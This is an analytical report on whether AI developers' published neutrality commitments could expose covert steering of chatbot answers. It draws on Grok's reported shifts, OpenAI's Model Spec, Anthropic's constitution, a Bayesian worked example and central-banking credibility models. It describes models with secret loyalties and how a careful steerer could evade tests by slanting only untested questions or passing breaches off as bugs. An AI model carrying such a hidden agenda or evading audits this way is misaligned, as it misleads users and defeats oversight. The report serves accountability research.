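# Public neutrality commitments as a way to detect covert steering of AI answers

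## How would a public neutrality commitment expose covert steering?

A neutrality commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that its system will not favour a side on contested questions, specific enough that outsiders can check it against the system's answers. Developers tend to make these statements in longer documents about how their models should behave. Some people who write and study those documents think publishing them could also expose covert steering, which is the undisclosed shaping of a system's answers to serve its owner, a government or another party rather than the user.

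In July 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, promised to correct what he called an "idiotic response", in which Grok had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), summarising a New York Times analysis, reports that by the next morning Grok's answer was low fertility rates, a theme Musk often raises.

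Outsiders could connect that change with Musk because he had announced it. He wrote "Will fix in the morning" in an X post quoted in The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Is Already Raging at Grok 4*. Without the post, outsiders would have seen only that a chatbot's answer changed from one day to the next, which happens for many reasons. Asking the chatbot for the reason doesn't settle the matter. When TheWrap challenged Grok over a different one-day reversal for *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader*, the reply included the phrase "my perspective evolves as I process new information". A language model generated that sentence, so it is not evidence of what xAI's engineers did or didn't do. The hope is that a neutrality commitment would give outsiders a standard for judging the second answer even without an announcement.

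### Where someone can change the answers

Steering can first enter through the training data. A language model starts by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, and whoever selects that text influences which views the model reproduces most readily. PolitiFact reported that Musk once asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok. Steering can also enter during post-training, which shapes how the model behaves, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Post-training slightly changes the numbers inside the model, so it leaves no written instruction that anyone could read.

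The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, is much quicker to change, and the developer can rewrite it within minutes. The Decoder reported that when Grok 3 put Donald Trump first among Americans who deserve the death penalty, xAI added a line to the prompt to stop such answers and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. The overnight switch to fertility rates would also fit a prompt edit, though speed alone does not prove which part of the system xAI changed.

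Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a developer can tilt an answer by choosing which sources the search favours. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A developer can also use an output filter to block or replace an answer after the model has written it. A promise about the model does not automatically cover these filters. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec is a public, versioned document describing how its models are intended to behave. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec covers the model and not the entire product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement.

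Although users see only the final answer, testing answers can reveal a change made at any of these points. Such a test can detect only a deviation, which is a measurable difference between the answers and a baseline. The baseline is either the stated norm or a dated record of earlier answers. Establishing whether the deviation came from a deliberate instruction, an ordinary update, the training data or chance is a separate task, called attribution.

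A developer could steer its chatbot openly by announcing that it argues for one political party, and users who disliked this could switch to another chatbot. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties*, governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer documents in a spec, but secret loyalties are designed to evade all three. The paper covers models whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. Covert steering is a somewhat broader category because it also includes a one-line prompt edit that doesn't change the model itself.

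It also matters who is steering. An owner can reach every part of the system and also made the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, observed that whoever can alter the highest-ranking instructions in OpenAI's scheme "ultimately has full control". A state usually has to work through the developer, by law or by pressure, or act without the developer's knowledge by recruiting an employee or planting text where the developer will collect it for training. States also act openly. Alan Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, cites a US executive order that requires the language models the government buys to be truthful and "transparent about ideological judgments". A developer that discovers a foreign government's interference has good reason to investigate and disclose it, but if the developer is doing the steering itself,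 by choice or under orders, it has a strong incentive to call the deviation a glitch.

### The argument, step by step

Put together from its scattered versions, the argument for a commitment as a detector runs like this:

1. The developer has published a norm for how its system treats contested questions.
2. Outsiders can compare the system's answers with the norm.
3. A breach of the norm is hard to explain innocently.
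4. Someone notices the breach.
5. Exposure costs the steerer something.

If all five hold, covert steering becomes riskier. Steering is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the chance of exposure multiplied by the harm exposure would do to the steerer, and the commitment is meant to raise that product. If any one of the five fails, most of the effect is lost.

A norm that testers can compare answers against is harder to publish than a vague one like "Our assistant is fair." OpenAI's 2026 post gives a good criterion: a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the norm. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also announced the release of prompts that OpenAI uses to test its own models, so outsiders have a starting point.

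A record of old answers can serve as a baseline for detecting change, but only a norm that the developer fixed beforehand settles which answers count as a breach. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) describes how the New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. The Times found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. This is solid evidence that the answers moved, but an owner can reply that the earlier answers were biased and the update corrected them, which is roughly what Musk says when he complains that Grok is too "woke".

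The argument depends most on its premise about innocent explanations, and OpenAI's own account gives reasons to doubt that premise. The company lists several ways its models can unintentionally depart from the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision of the text, can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and can never cover every situation. A model may also generalise from its training in ways the trainers did not foresee. In addition, OpenAI writes the Spec up to about three months ahead of its models' actual behaviour. This is sensible for a development target, but it means that for any given deviation the company can truthfully say the model has not caught up yet.

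Noticing covert steering also takes work, because somebody has to ask the right questions, keep the answers and repeat the test after each update. The consequences of exposure depend on who cares. Users might leave, a government client might cancel a contract, or the story might be forgotten in a week.

### What a steerer can still do

Someone who wants different answers can openly amend the commitment. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, gave an example in a talk at Yale Law School, where he was speaking for himself. He imagined Anthropic replacing the constitution with an instruction to do whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says. If the disclosure rules held, the steering would still happen, but the public would learn of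 the change and could protest.

This works only while the developer keeps publishing its full spec. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post pointed out that assuring people that the public text is the full and final spec means little without a promise to keep it that way, because a year later the company could make the real spec secret without breaking any commitment.

The steerer can instead leave the text alone and either breach it, which is the case the five premises address, or exploit its vague parts. Carlsmith concedes that readers can't tell from Claude's constitution what Claude will do in a great many cases, because it so often relies on the model to weigh considerations and be reasonable. Anyone who can influence that judgment on a disputed question can steer the answer without breaking a rule. Chan adds that pressure to demonstrate adherence could push developers to describe behaviours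 more vaguely, or to omit the ones they expect to find difficult. Developers have more reason to make fewer specific promises as outsiders get better at checking them.

### A worked example

An observer who sees slant can easily calculate how much to conclude from it with Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an observation under each possible cause into the chance of each cause given the observation. The figures here are illustrative.

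Say there is a 5% chance, before anyone looks, that somebody is steering a given system. A test counts the system as slanted when its answers to a set of contested questions favour one side by more than some margin, and 90% of steered systems show slant on this test. What remains is the false alarm rate, or how often the test reports slant when nobody has steered the system. Writing *s* for the share of steered systems that show slant and *f* for the false alarm rate:

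chance of steering, given slant = (0.05 × *s*) / (0.05 × *s* + 0.95 × *f*)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 systems, 50 are steered, and 45 of those show slant. If there is no norm and *f* is 60%, 570 of the 950 unsteered systems also show slant, so only 45 of the 615 slanted systems, or about 7%, are steered. A high *f* is plausible. eWeek, again citing the Times, reports that studies find most major chatbots lean left on political questions. Researchers attribute this to the training data and to reinforcement methods that encourage "kind and fair" responses, neither of which requires anyone to intend a slant.

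If the developer adopts a neutrality norm and keeps it, and *f* falls to 10% as a result, the number of unsteered systems showing slant drops to 95. The chance that a slanted system is steered then rises to 45 in 140, or about 32%. If the norm is tight and *f* is 2%, the chance is 45 in 64, or about 70%.

| Situation | Steered systems showing slant | Unsteered systems showing slant | Chance of steering if slant appears | Chance of steering if none appears |
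|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 90% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |
| A norm that the developer keeps | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| A tight norm that the developer keeps | 90% | 2% | 70% | 0.5% |
| A kept norm and a careful steerer | 20% | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |

The steered systems behave the same way in the top three rows, but the other systems do not. A neutrality norm makes unsteered systems slant their answers less often, so any slant that remains is stronger evidence of covert steering.

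Publication alone therefore achieves very little. The false alarm rate falls when the developer trains its system until accidental slant is rare, and a developer that published a statement and changed nothing else would still be in the top row. Stricter wording can even raise the false alarm rate for a while, because a narrower definition of acceptable answers turns more accidental slant into breaches unless training also reduces that slant. Chan similarly argues, on different grounds, that the benefits of a published spec are only likely to arise if the public has evidence about whether models adhere to it.

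Even with a kept norm, a 32% chance of steering means innocence is about twice as likely. That justifies asking the developer for the system prompt and a history of recent changes, but not making an accusation. The result also depends on the observer's starting estimate. If the observer had started at 20%, perhaps because the owner often promises to fix answers he dislikes, the same slant under the same norm would raise the chance to 69%.

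In the bottom row, the steerer knows about the test and shows slant only 20% of the time, against a false alarm rate of 10%. An observer who starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of steering ends at about 10% after a positive result and 4.5% after a negative one, so the test provides very little evidence. More testing would help in principle. Each independent finding of slant doubles the odds of steering in this row, so five would take the observer past even odds, compared with two for a careless steerer under the same norm. But findings from a single model are seldom independent, because one quirk of training can tilt hundreds of answers at once.

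If the careful steerer got down to 20% by steering less, the norm has limited the damage without catching anybody. But users are no better off if the steerer got there by steering on questions that testers don't ask.

### The published reasons for publishing

Developers first justified these documents as a way to tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour, a more modest aim than catching an owner who covertly steers answers. When OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would be useful to be clear "when something is a bug vs. a decision" (quoted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*). In its March 2026 post, OpenAI made nearly the same point, that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. In *Claude's new constitution*,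 Anthropic explains that publication lets readers tell intended from unintended behaviour, make informed choices and provide useful feedback.

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called for regulation, voluntary commitments or industry standards that would create an expectation of publishing such documents. Their essay, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, gives three reasons. Users could recognise unintended behaviour, and researchers could learn from the collected cases. Problems would be found and fixed sooner, as they tend to be with open-source code. Their top reason is that people deserve to know what goals and principles powerful AI systems are trained to follow, "as a matter of basic democratic rights". Kokotajlo and Ball also worry about an imbalance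 of power, but one caused by companies building very capable systems in secret. Neither their essay nor Anthropic's announcement mentions an owner tampering with answers.

Telling bugs from features also helps less against covert steering than it seems to. The distinction separates behaviour the developer intended and wrote down from behaviour the developer did not intend. Covert steering is intended but not written down. It looks exactly like a bug when compared with the published text, and a developer can call it one, apologise and patch it. The transparency argument therefore supports the detection argument only if bugs of this kind have become rare, and the worked example shows how rare they would need to be.

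OpenAI's stated reasons for publishing are accountability, feedback and coordination among its own staff, but the same post also describes the company's pledge not to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity. The AI Futures Project, a group that runs war games about advanced AI, addresses covert steering more directly. In *Make The Prompt Public*, the group says it wants to make it harder for AI systems to conspire secretly to enrich a few oligarchs. It reports that the crises in its games have sometimes depended on details such as whether a spec tells the AI to follow orders from the parent company's chief executive.

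Carlsmith gives the fullest version of this argument, presenting public constitutions, with public notice of every change, as one limited mechanism against abuse of AI-driven power by AI companies, including Anthropic. He acknowledges that it could fail because the company might not disclose a change, the public might not react, and the training data, which determines much of a model's behaviour, is not public. Chan doubts that the published text will help much with the worst cases, because a developer is unlikely to disclose a secret loyalty in a spec, and a model could then follow every published line and still have that loyalty.

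## What have AI developers committed to, and could anyone show a breach?

OpenAI's Model Spec contains several rules that outsiders could check an answer against, and Anthropic and xAI have also made promises. One way to grade these promises is to ask whether two people with opposite politics, given a clause and an answer, would both call the answer a breach. If so, a newspaper could make the same case in public, but otherwise the developer can always point to a reasonable person who sees nothing wrong.

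### OpenAI's rules for its models

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, under "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI says steering includes manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selectively emphasising or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics.

The words "of its own" weaken this commitment as a ban on covert steering. If an owner secretly instructs a model to favour one candidate, the agenda is the owner's, not the assistant's. A related rule, "No other objectives", limits the assistant to goals that follow from the instructions that apply to it, which include OpenAI's. Two strangers could agree that an answer left out an important fact, but they couldn't tell from the answer whose agenda the omission served.

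The section "Assume an objective point of view" gives testers more to check because it describes the answer itself. On factual questions, the assistant should follow the evidence. On moral questions, it should usually present relevant context without taking a stance, though it should plainly condemn genocide and slavery. Where people hold several views, it should give the strongest arguments for each and allot attention to each view according to how widely accepted and well supported it is. People who disagree about politics will often also disagree about how much acceptance and support each view has.

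Sample answers narrow the disagreement. For the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", OpenAI's approved answer has one paragraph on public services and fairness, another on investment, growth and capital flight, and a closing line about balancing these considerations. A conservative reader might still call it slightly tilted, because it uses "can" for the claim that higher taxes generate significant revenue, but "may" for unintended consequences and "could" for discouraging investment. OpenAI gives no example of a violating answer to this question, so nobody outside the company knows how much further an answer could tilt before OpenAI would call it a breach.

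The samples for "What's the story of Tiananmen Square?" are much clearer, and almost anyone would sort them the same way. The compliant answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre, and China's continuing censorship of the subject. One violating answer is a refusal to discuss it. Another covers the square's cultural importance and the founding of the People's Republic but leaves out the events of 1989.

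OpenAI also includes a sample about itself, in which a user asks for a critique of the company for not open-sourcing all its models. The assistant should write the critique, and replying that it can't criticise its creator is a violation. An owner who covertly steers an assistant's answers has an obvious reason to start with answers about the owner, so this sample should be useful to testers.

How much protection a rule gives depends on its level of authority. OpenAI uses five levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Instructions at a higher level override those below. Objectivity has user-level authority, so users and developers can change it, but only explicitly. The Tiananmen samples illustrate "No topic is off limits", which is one of the easiest rules to check but has only guideline authority, the lowest level, so context alone can override it. A tester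 who met a refusal could still object that the no-agenda section counts refusal as steering.

### What OpenAI may put in a system message

OpenAI's own system messages outrank the user-level rule on objectivity. Under that hierarchy alone, OpenAI could write a slanted system message for ChatGPT, and the model would be following the Spec by obeying it. OpenAI's promises about its own conduct, which it calls red-line principles, are the obstacle to writing such a message.

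In the October 2025 text, OpenAI promises to be transparent when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, for example through system messages or because of local laws. It also says that customisation, personalisation and localisation should never override any principle above the guideline level, except for legal compliance. This protects objectivity, which is one level above guidelines. Without this rule, the transparency promise would seem to allow a slanted system message as long as OpenAI announced it.

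In March 2026, OpenAI said its red-line principles include a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles in products like ChatGPT. This is probably a paraphrase of the existing text and not a new promise, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no update to the Spec between December 2025 and August 2026. The March wording is useful because it states outright a ban that otherwise has to be inferred from authority levels. It also differs from the October text in three ways that matter to anyone alleging a breach. It mentions no exception for legal compliance, adds the word "intentionally", and names only one channel, system messages.

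If someone obtained a ChatGPT system message that told the model to favour a political party, people would quickly agree that OpenAI had broken its commitment. If the message were vaguer, such as an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream media, they would argue about its intent. In either case, someone would first have to obtain the message, and OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that users and developers may not know that system messages exist.

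The March pledge also leaves out training. OpenAI could train a slant into a model without changing a system message, and this would not break the pledge. OpenAI partly fills this gap elsewhere in the Spec, where it states that the public version is fully consistent with its intended model behaviour. Deliberately training for an unpublished slant would make that statement false, but an accuser would need evidence of what OpenAI intended, such as instructions to human raters or testimony from an employee.

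OpenAI revised the Spec again on 18 August and 29 October 2026. According to its release notes, the August changes mostly concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and the model's own capabilities and limits. Mowshowitz compared the October version with the old text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red-line principles unchanged. OpenAI cut most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer rules, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it.

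One new sample makes this rule easy to test. A user who earlier called themselves a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on deference to federal agencies. The good answer reports what supporters and critics of the decision say, while the bad one opens by blaming the court's conservative majority for making the agencies' work harder. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that such a user should get both sides' arguments unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan view. A tester needs only two accounts and can state a political affiliation in one of them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new samples have overdetermined answers and don't teach what to do in difficult cases. Easy cases suit a tester because strangers agree on the answers, but someone steering carefully would do so in the difficult cases.

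Outsiders can usually find out what the Spec said on a given day. OpenAI put the text in a public repository in 2025 and said it planned to publish new versions there, though it would not write a blog post about every update. It is harder to tell which version applies to a given model, because the assistant is supposed to follow the version OpenAI trained it on and ignore earlier and later ones.

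### The exceptions

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) presents the Spec as a way to find out whether an answer that "feels off" is intentional. The Spec's exceptions make this harder. The broadest is in its overview, where OpenAI admits that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI said the same about the newest version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

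This exception covers every breach equally. OpenAI could narrow it by listing, with each version, the rules its models currently break and how often. It already measures compliance, as Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. If a model then began breaking a rule it had been following, OpenAI would find it harder to use the exception as an excuse.

The exception for legal compliance matters most when a government does the steering. If a law required slanted answers, OpenAI could comply without breaking its rule on customisation. It would still owe the public transparency about significant changes, but OpenAI decides which changes are significant, and a government that can require slanted answers may also be able to forbid OpenAI from disclosing them.

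Developers who build products on OpenAI's models have even more freedom. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the compliant answer is a flat no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It encourages but doesn't require developers to follow the red-line principles for consumer products, though its usage policies prohibit some forms of deception. A slanted answer from another company's app therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke its commitments. Testers need to use ChatGPT, preferably from a new account with no stored memories.

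### Anthropic, xAI and advertising

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. The rule on wording is the easiest to check, because independent reviewers could agree beforehand on pairs of neutral and loaded terms, such as "estate tax" and "death tax". Balance is as hard to assess under the constitution as under OpenAI's Spec, and the constitution leaves more to the model's judgment.

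xAI presents Grok as truth-seeking, and the company touts a commitment to unbiased output, according to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. A promise of truth lets strangers object to a false statement. A general promise to be unbiased gives them little to apply, because it doesn't tell them what an unbiased answer to any particular question would contain.

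OpenAI promised in 2026 that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. The promise is narrow and its subject is clear, but no one could detect a breach from a single answer. If ChatGPT recommends running shoes from a brand that advertises on it, the reason may be that the shoes are good. A tester would have to ask the same questions many times with and without advertising and check whether advertisers did better with it. The "No other objectives" rule partly overlaps with this promise, since it forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI. In the rule's example, a user who is short of money and has light needs asks about upgrading, and pushing the paid plan is a violation.

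| Promise | Could two strangers agree on a breach? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no agenda of the assistant's own | Rarely | An answer doesn't reveal whose agenda it serves |
| OpenAI: objective point of view | Only if the answer is lopsided | People disagree about how much attention each view deserves |
| OpenAI: no topic off limits | Yes | Context can override the rule |
| OpenAI: criticise OpenAI on request | Yes, if the model refuses | The model could comply with a feeble critique |
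| OpenAI: disclose significant adaptations | Yes, if they find an undisclosed one | OpenAI decides what is significant |
| OpenAI: no system messages that intentionally compromise objectivity | Yes, if they have a bluntly worded message | Users rarely see the message, and training is outside the pledge |
| Anthropic: balanced information and neutral terms | Often on terms, less often on balance | Much depends on Claude's judgment |
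| xAI: truth-seeking and unbiased | On false statements only | The promise doesn't define bias |
| OpenAI: advertisements don't influence answers | Not from one answer | Testers need a comparison without advertising |

### The problem of defining neutrality

A sceptic could object that this grading is pointless because neutrality doesn't exist. No developer claims to treat every viewpoint alike. *OpenAI* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls the Model Spec "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral" and cites the Spec's bans on praising violent extremism and on hateful content about protected groups.

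Fisher, Appel and colleagues make the fullest version of the objection in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are a political position too. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. The idea of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Developers also face technical obstacles, because training data and human feedback carry biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give some biased answers.

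Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think developers should approximate neutrality, and they borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. An approximate standard is enough for detecting breaches. A town could reasonably set its speed limit slightly above or below 50 kilometres an hour, but if the limit is 50, a driver doing 70 has clearly broken it. A developer likewise needs to choose a standard and publish it, so that even critics who dislike the standard can see when an answer violates it.

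Which form of neutrality a developer promises matters because some forms contradict each other. Fisher and colleagues describe eight techniques for approximating neutrality. A model can refuse a political question, give a related answer that avoids it, present all reasonable views, or answer with a label that discloses the bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, match each user's politics, or openly declare its slant. The last technique is to rely on a variety of models with different slants. Refusal is on this list, but OpenAI treats refusing a controversial topic as a violation. A developer that promised only "neutrality" could defend either refusing or answering.

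The technique of treating all users alike has a simple formal definition:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here *M* is the system, *x* is a question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of background information about the user, such as living in Texas or in California. The answers should be about the same with *K* as with *L*. Anyone with two accounts can check this, and OpenAI's sample about the committed Democrat applies the same idea. But an owner who gives every user the same slanted answer passes the test.

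Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposes a definition that could be used to detect a uniform slant. People from each side of a dispute read an answer and judge whether it fairly represents their view among others. The best answer is approved by the same percentage of each side, and that percentage is as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and presents it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

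Outsiders could use a survey to check whether an answer meets the equality half of this definition. Suppose 400 people from each side read an answer, and 60% of one side and 40% of the other approve. The margin of error on that 20-point gap is about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A developer could promise a gap of no more than 10 points on a published list of questions, and a polling firm could check it. For the "maximum" half, a critic can show that an answer falls short by producing a better one, but the developer can never prove that no better answer exists.

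Stray acknowledges that on a subject like the war in Gaza, people tend to see bias even in careful coverage, and the best possible answer might win only 20% approval from each side. Another difficulty is that someone has to decide which sides count, since a system that represented every fringe position, including that of flat-earthers, would be tiresome to use.

Political scientists have already measured how slanted people find AI answers. Harrison describes a study in which Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies. More than 10,000 people in the United States then rated the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, they rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both parties saw this slant, Republicans in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven.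 Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, at four times the level for Google's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

xAI's models had the second-highest left-leaning slant, according to Democrats and Republicans alike. By this measure xAI fell short of its own claim, and its critics could say so with numbers. But the slant ran against Musk's own views, so it is very unlikely that he ordered it. A company can miss its neutrality target badly without anybody steering.

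The same study suggests that developers could reduce accidental slant simply by prompting models to take a neutral stance. When the researchers did this, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality. The cost of measuring slant is a bigger obstacle. Hall says surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly, and that AI can't yet predict users' perceptions accurately. Stray is more hopeful that a model could learn to predict each side's approval. Until one can, outsiders will have to test a few questions with real people.

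Even a good definition of neutrality can conflict with a developer's other rules. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and Thinking Machines, another AI company, stress-tested published specifications by giving models from several companies scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict. Strong disagreement between the models often pointed to a contradiction or an ambiguity in the text. AI models that judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's Spec agreed with each other only moderately. This suggests that the two strangers might also disagree about whether an answer complies, although the researchers deliberately chose hard cases and ordinary questions should produce more agreement.

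### Accuracy as the rival promise

A developer could avoid much of this dispute by promising accuracy instead of neutrality, and the case for doing so is strong. Outsiders who suspect a false answer can check it against evidence from outside the company, without surveying 800 people or deciding which sides count. That evidence also doesn't change with public opinion. If a propaganda campaign persuades a third of a country that an election was stolen, a developer following a norm based on approval will have to treat that claim more respectfully. Someone who controlled both a television network and a chatbot could use the network to shift the baseline that was supposed to expose the chatbot's steering. Neutrality can also make a refuted claim look respectable by presenting it as one of two sides.

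An owner with oil investments might want a chatbot to sow doubt about climate change. When a user asks the factual question "Is climate change caused by human activity?", the chatbot replies that scientists are about evenly divided. This clearly breaches an accuracy norm, because the statement is false and anyone can check it against the scientific literature. But two strangers could disagree about whether it breaches a neutrality norm, because one may think the answer treats both sides fairly while the other thinks one side has not earned equal time. In a survey, the two sides' approval ratings might even be closer for the false answer than for the true one.

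On value questions, by contrast, a neutrality norm is more useful than an accuracy norm. If the paragraph of objections were deleted from OpenAI's approved answer about taxing the wealthy, the rest would argue that higher taxes pay for services and may be fairer. That argument contains no obviously false statement, so there is very little to challenge under an accuracy norm. Under a neutrality norm, outsiders from either party can see that the opponents' case is missing. A competent steerer would rarely need to lie. Stray points out that omission, selective examples and framing can all mislead without a false sentence, and that even the most biased media sources rarely lie outright.

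A promise of accuracy can also fail to catch steering on factual questions. OpenAI's evasive sample answer about Tiananmen Square could consist entirely of true statements about Chinese history. To rule out such an answer, the promise would also have to require answering the question and including the most important facts.

The better commitment is therefore to be accurate on factual questions and neutral on questions of value, which is roughly how OpenAI divides them already. Somebody still has to decide which questions are factual, and an owner could slant answers by misclassifying them, calling an established fact contested or a political preference settled. OpenAI illustrates its categories with easy examples, such as whether the Earth is flat and whether euthanasia should be legal, but many political questions mix the two. The debate over restricting immigration, for example, involves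 both whether immigration lowers wages, which is partly a matter of evidence, and a value judgment about whether that would be a reason to restrict it.

A developer could publish a sorted list of questions in advance and record every later change with a date. Moving a question would then be visible, and the developer would have to defend it. The list could not include controversies nobody had foreseen, and an owner may care most about the answers about those.

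## What does central banking teach about rules that outsiders can check?

A central bank's public promise to keep inflation low is much like a neutrality commitment. Once workers and lenders rely on it, the bank has something to gain by breaking it. When prices rise, the public often can't tell why. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how well such a promise holds when the only penalty for breaking it is lost credibility, and how much weaker it gets when people can't tell a breach from an accident.

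### Why sincere promises fail

A government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people were sure it would never pay for dams there, they would stay away. But they know the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, used this example to explain time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan today stops being the best once people have acted on it. Patents have the same problem. After someone has invented a drug, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but a government that allowed copying would get fewer new drugs.

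Fischer (1988) notes that before 1977, the case for binding rules had an obvious weakness, because a government could always adopt a good policy by choice. Kydland and Prescott answered that people act on what they expect a government to do later, so its freedom to choose later changes what they do now. Their argument doesn't require policymakers to have bad motives, and it assumes that everyone agrees on what the government should be trying to achieve. They wrote that policymakers should lack discretion for reasons other than being "stupid or evil".

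An AI developer could likewise be sincere when it publishes a neutrality commitment. Two years later, millions of people may rely on its chatbot for political information, and influencing them will be worth far more than it was at the start. The developer's sincerity at publication is therefore weak evidence of what it will do later.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules simple enough that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them. They also suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. A developer could likewise promise that changes to its neutrality rules will take effect, say, three months after it publishes them. The delay wouldn't prevent a secret breach, but it would stop an owner from getting different answers next week by amending the rules.

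### How much a reputation can enforce

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether a central bank's fear of losing its reputation could do the work of a law. In their model, the bank's cost in each period is

*z* = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The number *a* measures how harmful inflation is. The bank gains only from surprise inflation, which can temporarily lower unemployment or shrink the real value of the government's debts, and *b* measures the gain from each point of it.

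If the bank chooses freely in each period and takes expectations as given, one more point of inflation adds *a*π to its losses and *b* to its gains, so it chooses π = *b*/*a*, the discretionary level. But people can do the same calculation, so they expect *b*/*a* and inflation doesn't surprise them. The bank ends up with a loss of *b*²/(2*a*) and no gain. It would have had no loss if it could have bound itself to zero inflation.

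Now suppose people believe a promise of zero inflation. If the bank cheats and sets inflation at *b*/*a*, it gains *b*²/2*a* compared with keeping its promise. In the next period people expect inflation of *b*/*a*, and the bank loses *b*²/2*a* compared with a period in which people trust it and it keeps its promise. Trust returns after that. Because the loss comes later, the bank multiplies it by a discount factor *q* between 0 and 1. At *q* = 0.9, a loss of 100 next period counts as 90 today. The gain from cheating is always larger than the discounted loss, so people shouldn't believe the promise of zero inflation.

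They can believe a less ambitious promise. If the bank promises inflation of π, it compares

gain from cheating = (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − π)²

discounted loss of trust = *q*(*a*/2)[(*b*/*a*)² − π²]

The lowest believable promise is the one at which these are equal. Dividing both by (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − π) leaves *b*/*a* − π = *q*(*b*/*a* + π), which gives

π* = (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*)

At *q* = 0.9, this is about 5% of the discretionary level, so the prospect of a single period without trust eliminates about 95% of the excess inflation without legal enforcement.

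This encouraging result assumes that people notice every breach. Barro and Gordon's formula does not include a probability of detection, so this report adds one. If outsiders detect a breach with probability *d*, the expected loss is *d* times as large, so *dq* replaces *q*. A longer loss of trust makes the penalty larger. If the loss lasts five periods, *q* + *q*² + … + *q*⁵ replaces *q*, and if it is permanent, *q*/(1 − *q*) does. The table gives the lowest believable promise as a share of the discretionary level, at *q* = 0.9.

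| Chance that outsiders detect a breach | Trust lost for one period | Trust lost for five periods | Trust lost permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 83% | 46% | 5% |

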